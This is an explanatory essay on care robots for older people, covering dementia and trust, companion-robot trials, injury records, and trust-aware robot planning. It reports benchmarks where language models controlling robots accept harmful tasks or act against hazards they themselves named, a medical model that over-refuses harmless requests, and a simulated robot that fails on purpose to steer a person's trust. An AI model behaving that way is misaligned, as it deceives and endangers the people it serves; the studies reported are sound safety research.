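Even someone who accepts a robot may be able to judge only part of what it does. 人民网's *从能用到好用，养老机器人还要迈几道坎* (October 2026) described a woman at a Beijing care institution lying under a robot that gives moxibustion, a traditional heat treatment. Onlookers asked whether it burned and whether it found the right points on her back. She replied that it was warm and comfortable, which answered only the first question.

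### What care robots do, and how they can hurt people

Care robots differ in their tasks, and so in the injuries and other harms that a family should expect.

| What the robot does | Examples | Typical harm |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps someone company | Paro, a robotic seal; Hyodol, a Korean doll | Less human contact; distress when it breaks |
| Gives reminders | ElliQ, a talking tabletop device; Robbie | A missed or repeated dose; nagging |
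| Fetches things | Stretch | A person trips over it, or it brings the wrong object |
| Lifts people or supports their walking | Transfer hoists, robotic walkers | Falls, bruises and torn skin |

Harm from a companion robot develops slowly. 林 describes a 2026 study of older South Koreans who lived alone with a Hyodol, a companion robot in the form of a doll. The participants found comfort, mental stimulation and a sense of autonomy in it, but the researchers also saw over-reliance, frustration, and anxiety about a relationship in which person and robot had to look after each other. Staff have an obvious reason to stop using a lifting robot when a resident falls from it, but a family has no such clear signal when a woman gradually turns down invitations because she has her doll.

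Fetching can harm an older person, though it seems mild, partly because the robots are weak. *Situated Participatory Design* (2023), a study in an understaffed care facility, used an earlier version of the Stretch robot that could lift only 1.5 kg, and gives its full specifications. That is enough to bring someone a cup of water or the wrong bottle of pills. Even a light, slow robot can also knock over someone with poor balance.

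In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), residents and others involved in their care discussed a robot that would guide residents to the therapy room. They accepted that it might overtake people in the corridor, but not that it might push them aside. Fear alone can cause a fall, and they worried that any sudden fright could put a resident in danger. They also wanted the robot to seem to know where it was going, which would be reassuring. But a lost robot could give the same impression, and people in the mock fire at Georgia Tech followed a robot that had just lost its way.

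### Calibrated trust when the user has dementia

Calibrating trust in a robot normally depends on memory. A person notices the robot's mistake, remembers it, and relies on the robot less for that task. Someone with dementia may do none of this. She might be furious with the robot on Monday for waking her at 3 a.m. and have forgotten by Tuesday.

A user's condition also affects how well a care robot performs. Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2025), in *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care*, tested a conversational robot with five people with dementia. They enjoyed using it, but its speech recognition often failed to pick up what they said. Whether a robot is trustworthy therefore depends partly on who is using it. A spoken reminder may suit a man in the first year of his illness but only confuse him in the third, even though the software hasn't changed.

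An old woman who remembers taking her medicine can catch a care robot's mistaken reminders. Suppose the robot gives two reminders a day, and one in 500 is a mistaken repeat for a tablet she has already taken. That makes about 1.5 mistaken reminders a year. If she notices nine out of ten of them, she takes an extra dose about once in seven years. If she can't remember her last tablet and follows every reminder, she takes about three extra doses every two years, which is ten times as many from the same robot.

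One response is to have a relative or aide judge how far to trust the robot, since they can adjust their trust to its record. This works only if that person learns of the failures, and many happen while they are out. They need a log that shows which reminders the robot gave and whether anyone confirmed that the pill was gone.

Another approach is to give the robot only tasks in which misplaced trust does little damage. *MEMOR-E* (2026) takes this approach in its design of a mobile robot for people with Alzheimer's disease. The robot communicates through a tablet, takes only reversible actions, and neither handles objects nor dispenses medicine. Its designers plan to measure how often caregivers override it and how often users show distress. A locked dispenser that releases one dose at a time would also limit the damage by restoring the second check, since a user who followed a mistaken reminder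 would find the tray empty.

The user's own judgement is still useful evidence about a robot. People with dementia often keep some capacity to form habits and nearly always keep their likes and dislikes, so if a man pulls away from a robot each time it approaches, that is evidence about the robot, even if he can't say what it did. His agreement is harder to interpret, because a "yes" that the robot accepts as a decision may only be obedience. Brian can answer no when Robbie asks if he wants to exercise. But the visitors to the Hertfordshire house followed a faulty robot's odd instructions on "autopilot", and none of them was there because of memory loss.

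### What trials have found

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle et al., 2017) reports the largest trial of a companion robot, which found modest benefits. The trial included 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. Moyle and colleagues randomly assigned each facility to give its residents either 15 minutes alone with Paro, the robotic seal, three times a week for ten weeks, or the same time with a Paro whose robotic functions were switched off, or their usual care.

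In video recordings, residents with the working Paro showed more pleasure and less agitation than those with usual care. They also looked at it and talked to it more than other residents did with a switched-off Paro, which served as a plush toy, but the working robot had no other advantage over the toy. A standard agitation questionnaire found no difference between the three groups. For a family choosing a gift, a soft toy may provide much of the comfort at a small fraction of the price.

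Smaller trials also give mixed results. In a Norwegian trial with 53 nursing-home residents, Jøranson and colleagues (2016) found that among people with severe dementia, quality of life held steady in those who had group sessions with Paro and declined in those who did not. In New Zealand, Liang and colleagues (2017) tested Paro with 30 people with dementia who lived at home and their caregivers. The patients given Paro had livelier expressions and talked more with staff at their day centres, but their dementia symptoms did not differ from the control group's. Researchers could not conceal who had the robotic seal, so enthusiasm among staff may account for some of these effects.

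Evidence on robots that lead activities is thinner. In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) put a robot in the homes of nine people with dementia for a week. It ran daily sessions of cognitive stimulation therapy, which uses conversation and games to exercise memory and thinking. Participants completed nearly half of the sessions, a higher rate than is typical when relatives lead them. The robot saved relatives some work, but they often had to be there to start the sessions. A week is also too short for the novelty to wear off. The New Hampshire team plans a randomised trial, which would test reminders better than the reports of two grateful caregivers.

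Japan has used robots in nursing homes for longer than most countries. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021) analysed a 2017 survey of 860 Japanese homes. Those with robots had roughly 3 to 8% more staff than they would otherwise have had, mostly on flexible contracts, and less trouble keeping them. Because homes that buy robots may be better run in the first place, the economists compared regions with more and less generous robot subsidies, assuming that the subsidies affected staffing only through the robots. In later work they also linked robots to less use of physical restraints and fewer pressure sores.

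Those results ease the fear that robots will replace nursing home staff. They provide little evidence about companion robots such as Paro, since many of the Japanese machines were monitors that alert staff when a resident gets out of bed. They also don't show whether the extra staff spent more time talking with residents.

### Who counts the injuries?

Nobody appears to keep a systematic record of injuries involving care robots. American regulators collect reports on faulty medical devices and sample hospital visits for injuries from consumer products, but neither system is set up to identify care robots. The same machine might count as a medical device, a household appliance or a research prototype. If an older man trips over a robot at night, the hospital will probably record a fall without mentioning the robot.

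In Britain, the Institution of Mechanical Engineers has called for a national system to track the performance and safety of home care robots, and for a dedicated regulator. Its report, summarised in Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective*, says that the country has no clear framework for regulating these robots at home. New rules would start from existing international standards, such as ISO 13482 for personal care robots.

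*Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026), a review of robots built on large AI models, found that few studies systematically report how their systems fail or how caregivers should step in when a system is uncertain.

Without such records, the absence of injuries is weak evidence of safety. If five homes each use a robot for six months, that makes two and a half years of use. Even if nobody were hurt in that time, the true rate could be as high as one injury per home per year. Record-keeping is better in mining, where a regulator investigated a collision at Wilpinjong that hurt nobody and published the lessons.

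### Do companion robots only help by deceiving?

Some philosophers object even to companion robots that never injure anyone. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the Hands of Machines?*, argue that robots cannot meet older people's social and emotional needs, and that it is unethical to offer robots as a substitute for human company. Their argument about deception runs roughly as follows.

1. A companion robot does not care about anyone. It only behaves as if it did.
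2. A person gets the benefits of companionship from it only if she believes, at some level, that it cares.
3. Her benefit therefore rests on a false belief, which the people who make the robot and give it to her encourage.
4. People want to be loved and cared for, not merely to feel that they are, so comfort based on such a belief does not make her life go better.
5. Giving her the robot for company is therefore a deception that does not truly benefit her.

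Few critics deny that today's robots lack affection. They reply that people can enjoy caring for the robot. Many people like Paro because they can stroke and soothe it, and for someone who receives help all day, looking after something may be the attraction. A person can enjoy tending roses without thinking they return her feelings. This reply is weaker for robots that simulate a growing relationship. Banino (2026), in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot say it's not a pet*, describes the Familiar, a furry prototype whose personality is supposed to develop as its owner bonds with it. Its inventor, Colin Angle, speaks of machines that can "sustain human connection".

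The claim that comfort requires a false belief looks weakest. In the Australian trial, a switched-off toy seal did nearly as well as one that moved and responded, and it is hard to see how a switched-off toy would have made anyone believe it loved them. Banino notes that people name their robot vacuum cleaners and even mourn them when they stop working, presumably without believing that the machines loved them. Readers also cry over characters they know are invented. But the comparison with fiction assumes that a person can step back from the pretence. Someone with dementia may not be able to, and may worry all night that the seal is hungry. The Hyodol owners' anxiety about mutual care suggests that this is a real problem.

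Whether anyone has deceived a resident about a care robot depends on what they said and did. A nurse who puts Paro in a resident's lap and calls it a robot has not lied. If the resident later calls it her cat, the nurse must either play along or correct her, which may upset her that day and again the next. Nurses faced the same choice with dolls long before there were robots. A manufacturer has less excuse when it writes lines such as "I missed you" for a machine it sells to lonely people. Some laws now prohibit systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age.

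The deepest disagreement is over whether comfort has value when it rests on a mistake. Most people would not want a life of pleasant illusions, and Sparrow and Sparrow are right that someone planning her own old age may object to spending it with a machine that fakes affection. The objection has less force for a woman who is frightened now and cannot remember the truth for more than a minute, because relief from fear is good for her whatever caused it. Any wishes she expressed earlier should still matter, and families could ask about robots while a parent is able to answer.

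The argument is strongest when robots replace people, because they then take away real human contact as well as offering an imitation of it. Sparrow and Sparrow predict that financial pressure would lead care homes to replace staff with robots, whatever the designers intended. The Japanese staffing figures count against that prediction so far, but Japan has a severe shortage of care workers, which makes it easier for homes to use robots without cutting staff.

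Deception is also much less of a worry when a robot's benefit has nothing to do with affection. Amanda Sharkey's *Robots and Human Dignity* (2014) considers how robots might expand or limit what older people are able to do and be. Brian Marquis's washing prompts are a hopeful example. He doesn't need to believe anything false about Robbie to benefit from them, and a machine's reminder to wash his armpits may be less humiliating than his wife's. Downs quotes a caregiver who valued her husband's satisfaction at "being able to do things on his own". A robot that helped someone use the toilet alone would protect her privacy, as long as it did not film her.

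### Humanoids at home and the people behind them

Several companies want to put robots with two arms and two legs into ordinary homes. The best known is NEO, from 1X, which began taking orders in October 2025 at $20,000. TIME's *1X Neo* (2026) put it among the year's best inventions. 1X sells it as a household helper, not a care robot, but an older person who needs help around the house is an obvious customer.

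A two-legged robot can fall on someone. NEO is about 1.68 metres tall and weighs about 30 kg. If it toppled, its centre of mass would drop roughly 0.8 metres, releasing about 235 joules, as much as a 10 kg sack falling from a ceiling. Its soft covering would spread the blow, and only part of the energy would reach a person it struck. Still, a fall that bruises a healthy adult can break an older woman's hip. O'Brien writes that humanoids remain far from useful in most homes and that a humanoid that trips endangers people with limited mobility.

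Switching off a humanoid robot may not make it safe. A robot on two legs has to keep balancing, so if someone cuts the power while it is leaning over a bed, it may collapse onto the person lying there. The Stretch robot has a wheeled base, so it stays upright if it loses power.

A robot's human shape also affects what people expect of it. Aaron Edsinger, Hello Robot's chief executive, told O'Brien that people expect a great deal of a robot that looks like a person, whereas they have compared Stretch to a coat rack. He sells Stretch, but his point is plausible, because people are unlikely to assume that a robot resembling a coat rack knows first aid. In *Robots are nearly ready to provide home care*, Flaig reports that Helen Meese, who wrote the British engineers' report, says humanoids can also intimidate people with dementia, some of whom respond more readily to an animal's face.

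NEO raises a further problem because a person sometimes controls it. When 1X launched NEO, the company said its staff could operate the robot remotely for chores it had not learned, and see through its cameras as they did. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried it that year, a person operated it for everything she saw it do. 1X said operators could connect only with the owner's approval, and owners could blur people in the picture and mark rooms as off limits.

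These controls suit an owner who lives alone with the robot and understands it. But a son might approve a session in which his mother, who has dementia, is the one on camera. She might see the robot walk in and not know that a stranger is watching her, or that nobody was operating the same robot an hour earlier. Whether she should trust it would depend on the stranger's training and honesty as well as on the machine. But a remote operator who sees her on the floor can recognise what has happened and call for help, which a reminder robot may not do.

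Remote control is common in research on care robots too. In *Situated Participatory Design*, operators drove Stretch with a game controller and typed sentences for it to speak. They had to add three cameras because the robot's own view was too poor.

### Robots that take instructions in plain language

Robbie follows a list on the wall. Many developers want robots to follow spoken requests instead, and they use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to turn those requests into actions. The robot then needs a way to identify requests it should refuse.

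In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested four chatbots from December 2023. They asked each one to imagine controlling a robot and to rate a list of tasks as acceptable or unacceptable, and as feasible or impossible. The list mixed household chores with 31 harmful tasks, many of which described an act without naming it as a crime. HuggingChat accepted ten of the harmful tasks, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Microsoft's CoPilot one.

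All four chatbots accepted a task that involved taking away people's mobility aids, such as wheelchairs and canes, without their permission. For someone who can't walk unaided, this amounts to confinement. Accepting the task is unsafe even if a chatbot read it as tidying up, which it might have, since care aides do move walkers out of the way. A robot that moves a walker into the corner strands its owner whether it is tidying up or following a cruel instruction.

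Azeem and colleagues counted a model as unsafe if it failed even once, as an engineer would with a critical aircraft part, so their finding that every model failed doesn't show how often failures would occur. They ran each prompt once in each of two versions, and no robot moved during the tests. In a separate test of what expression a robot should show to different people, one small model, Mistral 7B, returned sadness for those described as "old" or "elderly". When a journal published the research, King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) quoted Azeem as saying that such systems should meet standards at least as high as those for a new medical device or drug.

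Newer language models are still not safe enough to control a robot in a patient's room. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated robot in such a room, such as giving patient A the medicine labelled for patient B. On average, the models' responses broke at least one principle of American medical ethics 54.4% of the time. The median rate was 23.7% for companies' closed models and 72.8% for models that anyone can download, and more recent models were generally safer. Models refused plausible-sounding instructions, such as adjusting a device or ignoring an alarm, less often than plainly destructive ones.

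Attempts at a simple fix failed. Nakao and Takemoto found that extra training on medical material made models safer in only seven of 14 comparisons. Reminding the worst models to behave responsibly reduced their violation rate from 90.1% to 84.6%. For one medical model, the reminder raised refusals of harmless requests from 7% to 96%, so a robot using it would usually refuse to bring a thirsty patient water. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because another language model scored the responses and people checked only 45 of them.

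Both studies mostly used instructions that were harmful as worded. An older person at home is more likely to make an innocent request that is dangerous because of something in the room. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with 12 models that can interpret images, including the current flagships from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models controlled a simulated robot arm in 91 hazardous household scenes. In one, a cat sat in the path of a microwave door that the model was told to close.

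When the researchers asked whether carrying out the instruction would be risky, 10 of the 12 models answered yes for more than 87% of the hazardous scenes. But when the models controlled the arm, only two refused in more than 70% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra classed closing the microwave near the cat as risky, then closed the door and hit the cat. In about half of the harmful attempts, the model never mentioned the hazard or the victim. Models did especially badly with poisons, where tasks such as putting medicine within a child's reach ended in a dangerous arrangement 61.1% of the time.

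The scenes were simulated, and the researchers limited the models to brief reasoning and reworded many instructions to disguise the danger. The victims were babies, pets and a human hand, never a frail adult. Even so, the gap between the models' answers and their actions matters for trust. A daughter who wants to know if a robot is safe for her father might ask it what it would do if he left a tea towel on the stove. A correct answer would naturally reassure her, but these results suggest that it would be poor evidence of what the robot will do.

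Begum told Sanborn that general-purpose AI was not yet ready for robots that serve people directly, so her team tailors each robot to one household. A robot that can only play videos and give reminders from a list can't take away a wheelchair, even if someone tells it to. But one of the caregivers in Downs's study strongly wanted the robot to do more, and Downs suggests two-way conversation and physical abilities as next steps. These would make the robot more useful to a family with no other help, but would also give it more ways to hurt someone who depends on it.

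## How a robot estimates trust and plans around it

Robbie gives the same reminders whether or not the person trusts it. A trust-aware robot might start with an easy task or ask for help if it estimated that the person's trust was low. The driver monitors in the two Fords were simpler systems of a similar kind, but they did not estimate what the driver thought the car could do.

### Signs of trust

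The most direct way to find out whether someone trusts a robot is to ask them. Many researchers use Muir's questionnaire, in which people say how predictable the robot is, how far they can count on it, whether it will cope with similar situations in future, and how much they trust it overall. But a robot can't keep interrupting someone with questions, least of all a driver in traffic. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of 30 years of research, adds that people's memories distort their answers, and that these answers don't fully match how much they actually rely on the technology.

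A robot can instead record when a person takes over from it, which needs no extra equipment. However, *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that people may rely on a machine they don't think is trustworthy. Low-stakes choices are also weak evidence of trust, because most people will let a robot pick up a plastic bottle whether or not they trust it. Nor can a record of takeovers distinguish a driver who trusts the car completely from one who is asleep, since neither touches the wheel.

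Between takeovers, a robot can use a person's gaze as evidence of trust. In the driving simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), higher trust in the automation was associated with less attention to monitoring it. But a driver may also look away because her phone rings, and a person may stare at a robot out of curiosity rather than distrust.

Sensors on the body can continuously record heartbeat, sweating, muscle tension or brain activity without interrupting anyone. But effort, fear and a warm room affect the same signals. Wacquez and colleagues warn that no single signal of trust is perfectly reliable. They suggest that robots also monitor behaviour that may show how much a person trusts them, such as double-checking the robot's work.

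### How accurate are the estimates?

*PPTP* (Guo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested a trust estimator on 30 people aged 18 to 32. Each person took turns with a robot arm to stack ten blocks and rated their trust after every block. Sensors recorded their heartbeat, sweating and muscle activity, and cameras measured how crooked the stack was. The estimator used these measurements to classify trust as low, medium or high, and was right 81.1% of the time. It was right 73.1% of the time using the state of the stack alone, so the body sensors added only eight percentage points.

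It is also unclear how much of this was trust. People did the task in three versions, seeing the blocks directly, through cameras, or through cameras with the picture inverted. Ratings of both trust and mental workload were lowest in the easiest version and highest in the hardest. People may well trust a helper more when they are struggling, but a program trained on these data could score well by detecting effort rather than trust. To separate trust from effort, researchers would need a hard task with a robot that people had good reason to distrust.

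A robot might also estimate trust from how people move. In an experiment reported in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2025), 14 people held out a beaker while a robot arm poured in coarse salt, which they believed was a hazardous chemical. After each pour, they chose whether the latest motion or their previous favourite made them trust the robot more. A program learned to predict their choices from signs such as how quickly they reacted, which way they faced and how much they moved. It was right 84.07% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

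That figure may be too high for real use. The experiment produced only 210 answers, so the researchers added 630 synthetic ones and labelled each according to its nearest real neighbours. They seem to have done this before setting aside data for testing. If so, many of the test examples were easy because of how they were made. The analysis also revealed a problem for any estimator that treats everyone alike, because paying less attention to the task was a sign of more trust in the new motion for one participant and less trust for another.

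More sensors do not remove the problem of individual differences. Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, combined measurements of the heart, breathing, skin, brain and eyes with a record of button clicks. Twelve people supervised a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. The model accounted for 64% of the variation in trust ratings from trials not used to build it. But those trials came from the same 12 people, so the model may partly have learned which people tend to give high ratings.

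In *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026) estimated trust in the same task from brain activity alone. Their model followed trust over time and matched people's ratings better than one that treated each moment separately. They note that methods of this kind still have trouble generalising. Both experiments required a cap of electrodes, which few drivers would wear and might distress someone with dementia.

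A robot can't detect overtrust from an estimate of trust alone, even a perfect one, because overtrust also depends on what the robot can do. Suppose a car could detect overtrust directly, and correctly classified 81% of the drivers who overtrusted it and 81% of those who didn't. If 100 out of 1,000 drivers overtrusted the car, it would warn 81 of them, but it would also warn 171 of the other 900. Only about a third of its warnings would go to drivers who overtrusted it.

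### Planning around a hidden quantity

A robot can use an uncertain estimate of trust if it tracks the uncertainty. *Trust-aware control in proximate human-robot teaming* (Washburn, Matsumoto and Riek, 2021) credits Xu and Dudek's 2016 robot controller as the first to adjust to live estimates of trust. It ran an all-terrain vehicle that followed the boundaries between types of terrain. Every three seconds, it updated its estimate from the vehicle's performance and the operator's interventions and occasional reports that trust was rising or falling. When trust fell, the vehicle changed its behaviour to restore it.

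That controller responded to trust the operator had already lost. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) wanted a robot to choose its actions partly for their effect on later trust. In their example, a robot arm and a person clear a table holding three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time. The person sees which object it is and either lets the robot continue or picks the object up herself.

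Chen and colleagues model this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to plan a series of actions when some facts are hidden. In their version, the trust-POMDP, each state combines x, which records whether each object is still on the table, with θ, the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7. With five objects, x has 32 possible values, so there are 32 × 7 = 224 states. The robot can't observe θ, so it keeps a probability for each level of trust. Together, these probabilities are called its belief. The solution is a policy, which specifies an action for every combination of x and belief.

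The team scores points for each object:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | +1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Can | +2 | −4 | 0 | 67% |
| Glass | +3 | −9 | 0 | 75% |

The last column applies the rule L / (G + L) for when relying on a machine is worthwhile. The result is 9 / (3 + 9), or 75%, for the glass and 4 / (2 + 4), or 67%, for the can. Dropping a sealed bottle does no harm, so the person risks nothing by letting the robot try.

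The model also needs a rule for how trust changes and a rule for how it affects the person's choice. Chen and colleagues fitted both to data from 222 people online, who watched videos of the robot and reported their trust after each object. The rule for how trust changes is

new θ = αθ + β + random variation,

where α, β and the amount of variation depend on what just happened, such as "the robot picked up a bottle" or "the person took the glass". If α were 0.8 and β were 1.4 after a success, someone at trust level 2 would move to 3 on average, while someone at 6 would move only to 6.2. The data showed a similar pattern. Success raised trust most in people who had little, and failure lowered it most in people who had a lot. When people stepped in, their trust stayed the same or fell slightly.

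The rule for the person's choice has two steps. Trust first determines b, the chance of success she expects for that object:

b = S(γθ + η).

Her expected reward then determines how likely she is to let the robot continue:

P(let it continue) = S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure).

S(z) is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability, and γ and η are fitted for each kind of object. At the break-even point, the expected reward is zero and S(0) is 50%, so she is equally likely to step in or not. Above that point, she becomes more likely to leave the robot alone, but she might still step in.

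This model fitted people's choices slightly better than one that ignored trust (log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40), but it has at least three more adjustable parameters. The two models score about the same on the Akaike criterion, a common test that penalises extra parameters. The evidence here that accounting for trust improves predictions of a person's next choice is therefore weaker than the robot's later success might suggest.

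### One update of the robot's belief

This example simplifies trust to two levels. A person with high trust thinks the robot has a 90% chance of picking up any object safely, and a person with low trust thinks it has a 60% chance. The robot starts by assigning a 50% probability to each level, then reaches for the glass.

With high trust, the person's expected reward for letting it continue is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, and S(1.8) is 86%. With low trust, it is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 9 = −1.8, and S(−1.8) is 14%. If she lets the robot continue, the probability that she has high trust rises to

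(0.5 × 0.86) / (0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.14) = 86%.

If she takes the glass herself, it falls to 14%.

The robot then accounts for how the outcome changes the person's trust. Suppose it picks up the glass safely, and such a success gives high trust to 30% of people who had low trust. The robot's estimate of the probability that the person has high trust rises again, from 86% to about 90% (0.86 + 0.3 × 0.14).

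The robot would have learned almost nothing about the person's trust from a bottle. People with high trust would let it continue 71% of the time and people with low trust 65%, so being allowed to continue would raise its belief that the person has high trust only from 50% to 52%. With the can, the belief would rise to 67%. Risky objects are therefore better tests of trust, but dropping them also brings the largest penalty. The POMDP weighs the points available now against what the robot can learn and how it can change the person's trust for later objects.

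### Clearing the table

Chen and colleagues tested the resulting policy on 201 people online and 20 people with a real robot. The online participants watched videos and chose when to step in. About half of each group got the trust-POMDP robot, and the rest got a "myopic" robot, whose model of people left out trust. The myopic robot started with the glass, the most valuable object. The trust-POMDP robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. Participants still filled in Muir's questionnaire, but the robot did not use their answers.

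Teams with the trust-POMDP robot scored significantly more points in both experiments because people stepped in less. In the online experiment, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. With the real robot, nobody stepped in for the can, and people stepped in 71% less often for the glass, which corresponds to two people out of ten instead of seven.

Average trust, though, did not differ significantly between the two groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes affect trust more than late ones. People who let the myopic robot take the glass at the start gained a lot of trust, which made up for the people who stopped it. The trust-POMDP robot's advantage therefore came from reaching for the glass after people had watched it pick up four other objects.

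A designer could have produced the same timing without estimating trust, by giving the robot a fixed order that starts with the bottles and ends with the glass. The experiments compared the trust-POMDP robot only with one that did the riskiest task first, so they are good evidence for starting with easy tasks but do not show that tracking each person's trust works better than that fixed order.

The robot also never failed in these experiments, so every intervention lost the team at least one point that the robot would have earned. A policy that prevented all interventions would have got a perfect score. If the robot had sometimes dropped glasses, some interventions would have been valuable, and reducing them by 71% could have left the team worse off.

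### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues considered an unreliable robot only in simulation. They assumed that it would drop the glass nine times out of ten, so letting it try would lose an average of 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 3 = 7.8 points. The robot's best policy was then to reach for the glass first, while people's trust was low and they were likely to take it themselves.

The researchers next allowed the robot to fail deliberately with any object, and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. Under the new policy, the robot reached for the can first, to test the simulated person's trust. If she took the can herself, the robot judged her trust to be low and went on to the glass. If she let the robot have it, the robot judged her trust to be high and deliberately failed with the bottles, so that she would be likely to step in when it reached for the glass.

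The lower reward for bottles makes this plan far more attractive. At the original reward, the robot gives up 3 points by failing with three bottles, so the plan is worthwhile only if it raises the chance that the person takes the glass by about 38 percentage points (3 / 7.8). At the reduced reward, the robot gives up 0.9 points and needs an increase of 12 percentage points.

Across 10,000 simulated runs, the deliberate-failure policy scored −1.36 points on average, compared with −1.65 for a policy that tried to keep trust as high as possible. The difference supports Chen and colleagues' argument that a robot should not simply maximise trust. But both scores are worse than the zero the team would have scored if the person had cleared the whole table herself. The researchers did not try the policy on people, who might notice that the failures were deliberate or stop using the robot. Misleading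 someone in this way also raises ethical questions. Chen and colleagues' arm could not speak, but a robot that could might simply tell the person that it often drops glasses.

### Robots that ask for help

A robot can also ask its supervisor to do a difficult task. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) presents a POMDP that decides when the robot should ask. In the simulation, a mobile robot collected objects from grocery shelves while a person watched through cameras. The robot could try to collect an object by itself or ask the person to take over with a joystick, and the person could interrupt it. Together, the person and robot scored 3 points if the robot succeeded alone, 1 if it asked for help, 0 if the person interrupted, and −4 if it failed.

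The robot succeeded 97% of the time with easy objects and 75% of the time with hard ones, which had obstacles in the way. From 33 people's behaviour, the researchers estimated that a supervisor started with high trust 82% of the time. With hard objects, supervisors let the robot continue 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% of the time when it was low. With easy objects, trust made almost no difference to whether they let it continue.

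Under the resulting policy, the robot never asked for help with easy objects. With hard ones, it asked unless it put the probability that the supervisor had high trust above about 0.73. Comparing the expected points for a single hard object gives the same threshold. An uninterrupted attempt is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points, and asking for help is worth 1, so trying alone is better if the supervisor lets the robot continue at least 80% of the time. The chance that the supervisor does so is 43% if trust is low and 94% if it is high, and it reaches 80% when the probability of high trust is about 0.73. Planning further ahead seems to have changed the threshold very little.

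The robot starts with a belief of 0.82 that the supervisor's trust is high, so it tries the first hard object alone. If the supervisor interrupts, this is a bad experience under the published formula, and the belief falls to 0.57 (0.82 × 0.67 + 0.18 × 0.12). The robot then asks for help with the next hard object. In the model, a request for help turns low trust into high trust 13% of the time. If nothing else changed the belief, it would take four such requests to bring it back above 0.73.

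The evidence for this recovery is weak, because supervisors in the study rarely had low trust. The 13% estimate has a standard error of 17 percentage points, so asking for help may not raise trust at all. In that case, the robot would still go back to trying alone after four requests, because it would wrongly estimate that the supervisor's trust had probably recovered. A supervisor whose trust was still low would interrupt it more than half the time.

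The researchers then tested the policy on 18 new participants. Each worked with the trust-aware robot, which sometimes asked for help, and with a robot that ignored trust and never asked. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other, and participants reported more trust in the trust-aware robot.

A third robot, which asked for help with every hard object, would also have been a fair comparison. Based on the researchers' averages, it would have scored about 76 over the 20 easy and 20 hard objects. If so, roughly half of the 15-point gain came from asking for help at all, and the rest from using trust to decide when to ask. The rival robot, which ignored trust, never asked because the researchers' calculation valued trying a hard object alone very slightly higher than asking, at 1.02 points against 1.

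### Has any trust-aware robot left the laboratory?

No trust-aware planner of this kind appears to be in ordinary use. The driver monitors in production cars come closest, but they estimate attention, not trust. Campagna's team plans to run its estimator live and let the robot adapt to the estimates, but has not yet done so. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fits a model to people's behaviour with a delivery robot, but also defers the policy that would use the model to a later experiment.

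Researchers have applied the idea to driving, mostly in simulators. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), Yu, Dong and colleagues tested a planner on 21 people in a driving simulator. The planner chose a route through a town where the car might meet a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck, and the driver could take over each time. Their method lets a designer set levels of trust that the plan must meet. In their example, the car had to visit three junctions, keep trust at 2 or above out of 7, and arrive with at least an even chance that trust was 6 or 7.

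Both requirements set only a minimum level of trust, so a car could meet them even if its driver trusted it far more than it deserved. The method could also set a maximum, but to choose one, someone would have to know how well the car handles pedestrians, obstacles and trucks.

The approach closest to road driving is the planner in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), which controls a car that repeatedly has to merge in front of the same human driver. If the car always gives way, the driver learns to block it. If it behaves unpredictably, the driver becomes more cautious and lets it in, but trusts it less. The planner therefore estimates how much the driver expects the car to give way. It makes the car behave unpredictably when fewer than 60% of recent merges have succeeded or when the driver seems to expect the car to give way, and predictably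 otherwise.

Thirty people drove against three versions of the car in a simulator, with 20 merges each. On a scale from 1 to 7, median trust was 5 for the version that was always predictable, 2 for the one that always acted unpredictably to influence drivers, and 3 for the one that switched between the two. The switching car got drivers to yield about as well as the unpredictable one.

Mun and colleagues then tested the switching version on a small electric vehicle, which repeatedly merged in front of another driven by a person. The software ran in real time, and the driver consistently gave way. The merges were staged and scaled down, with very precise satellite positioning, and the researchers reported no trust ratings. The tests show that the software can control a real vehicle, but not how it would affect drivers who meet it unexpectedly on a public road.

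### When the robot is wrong about itself

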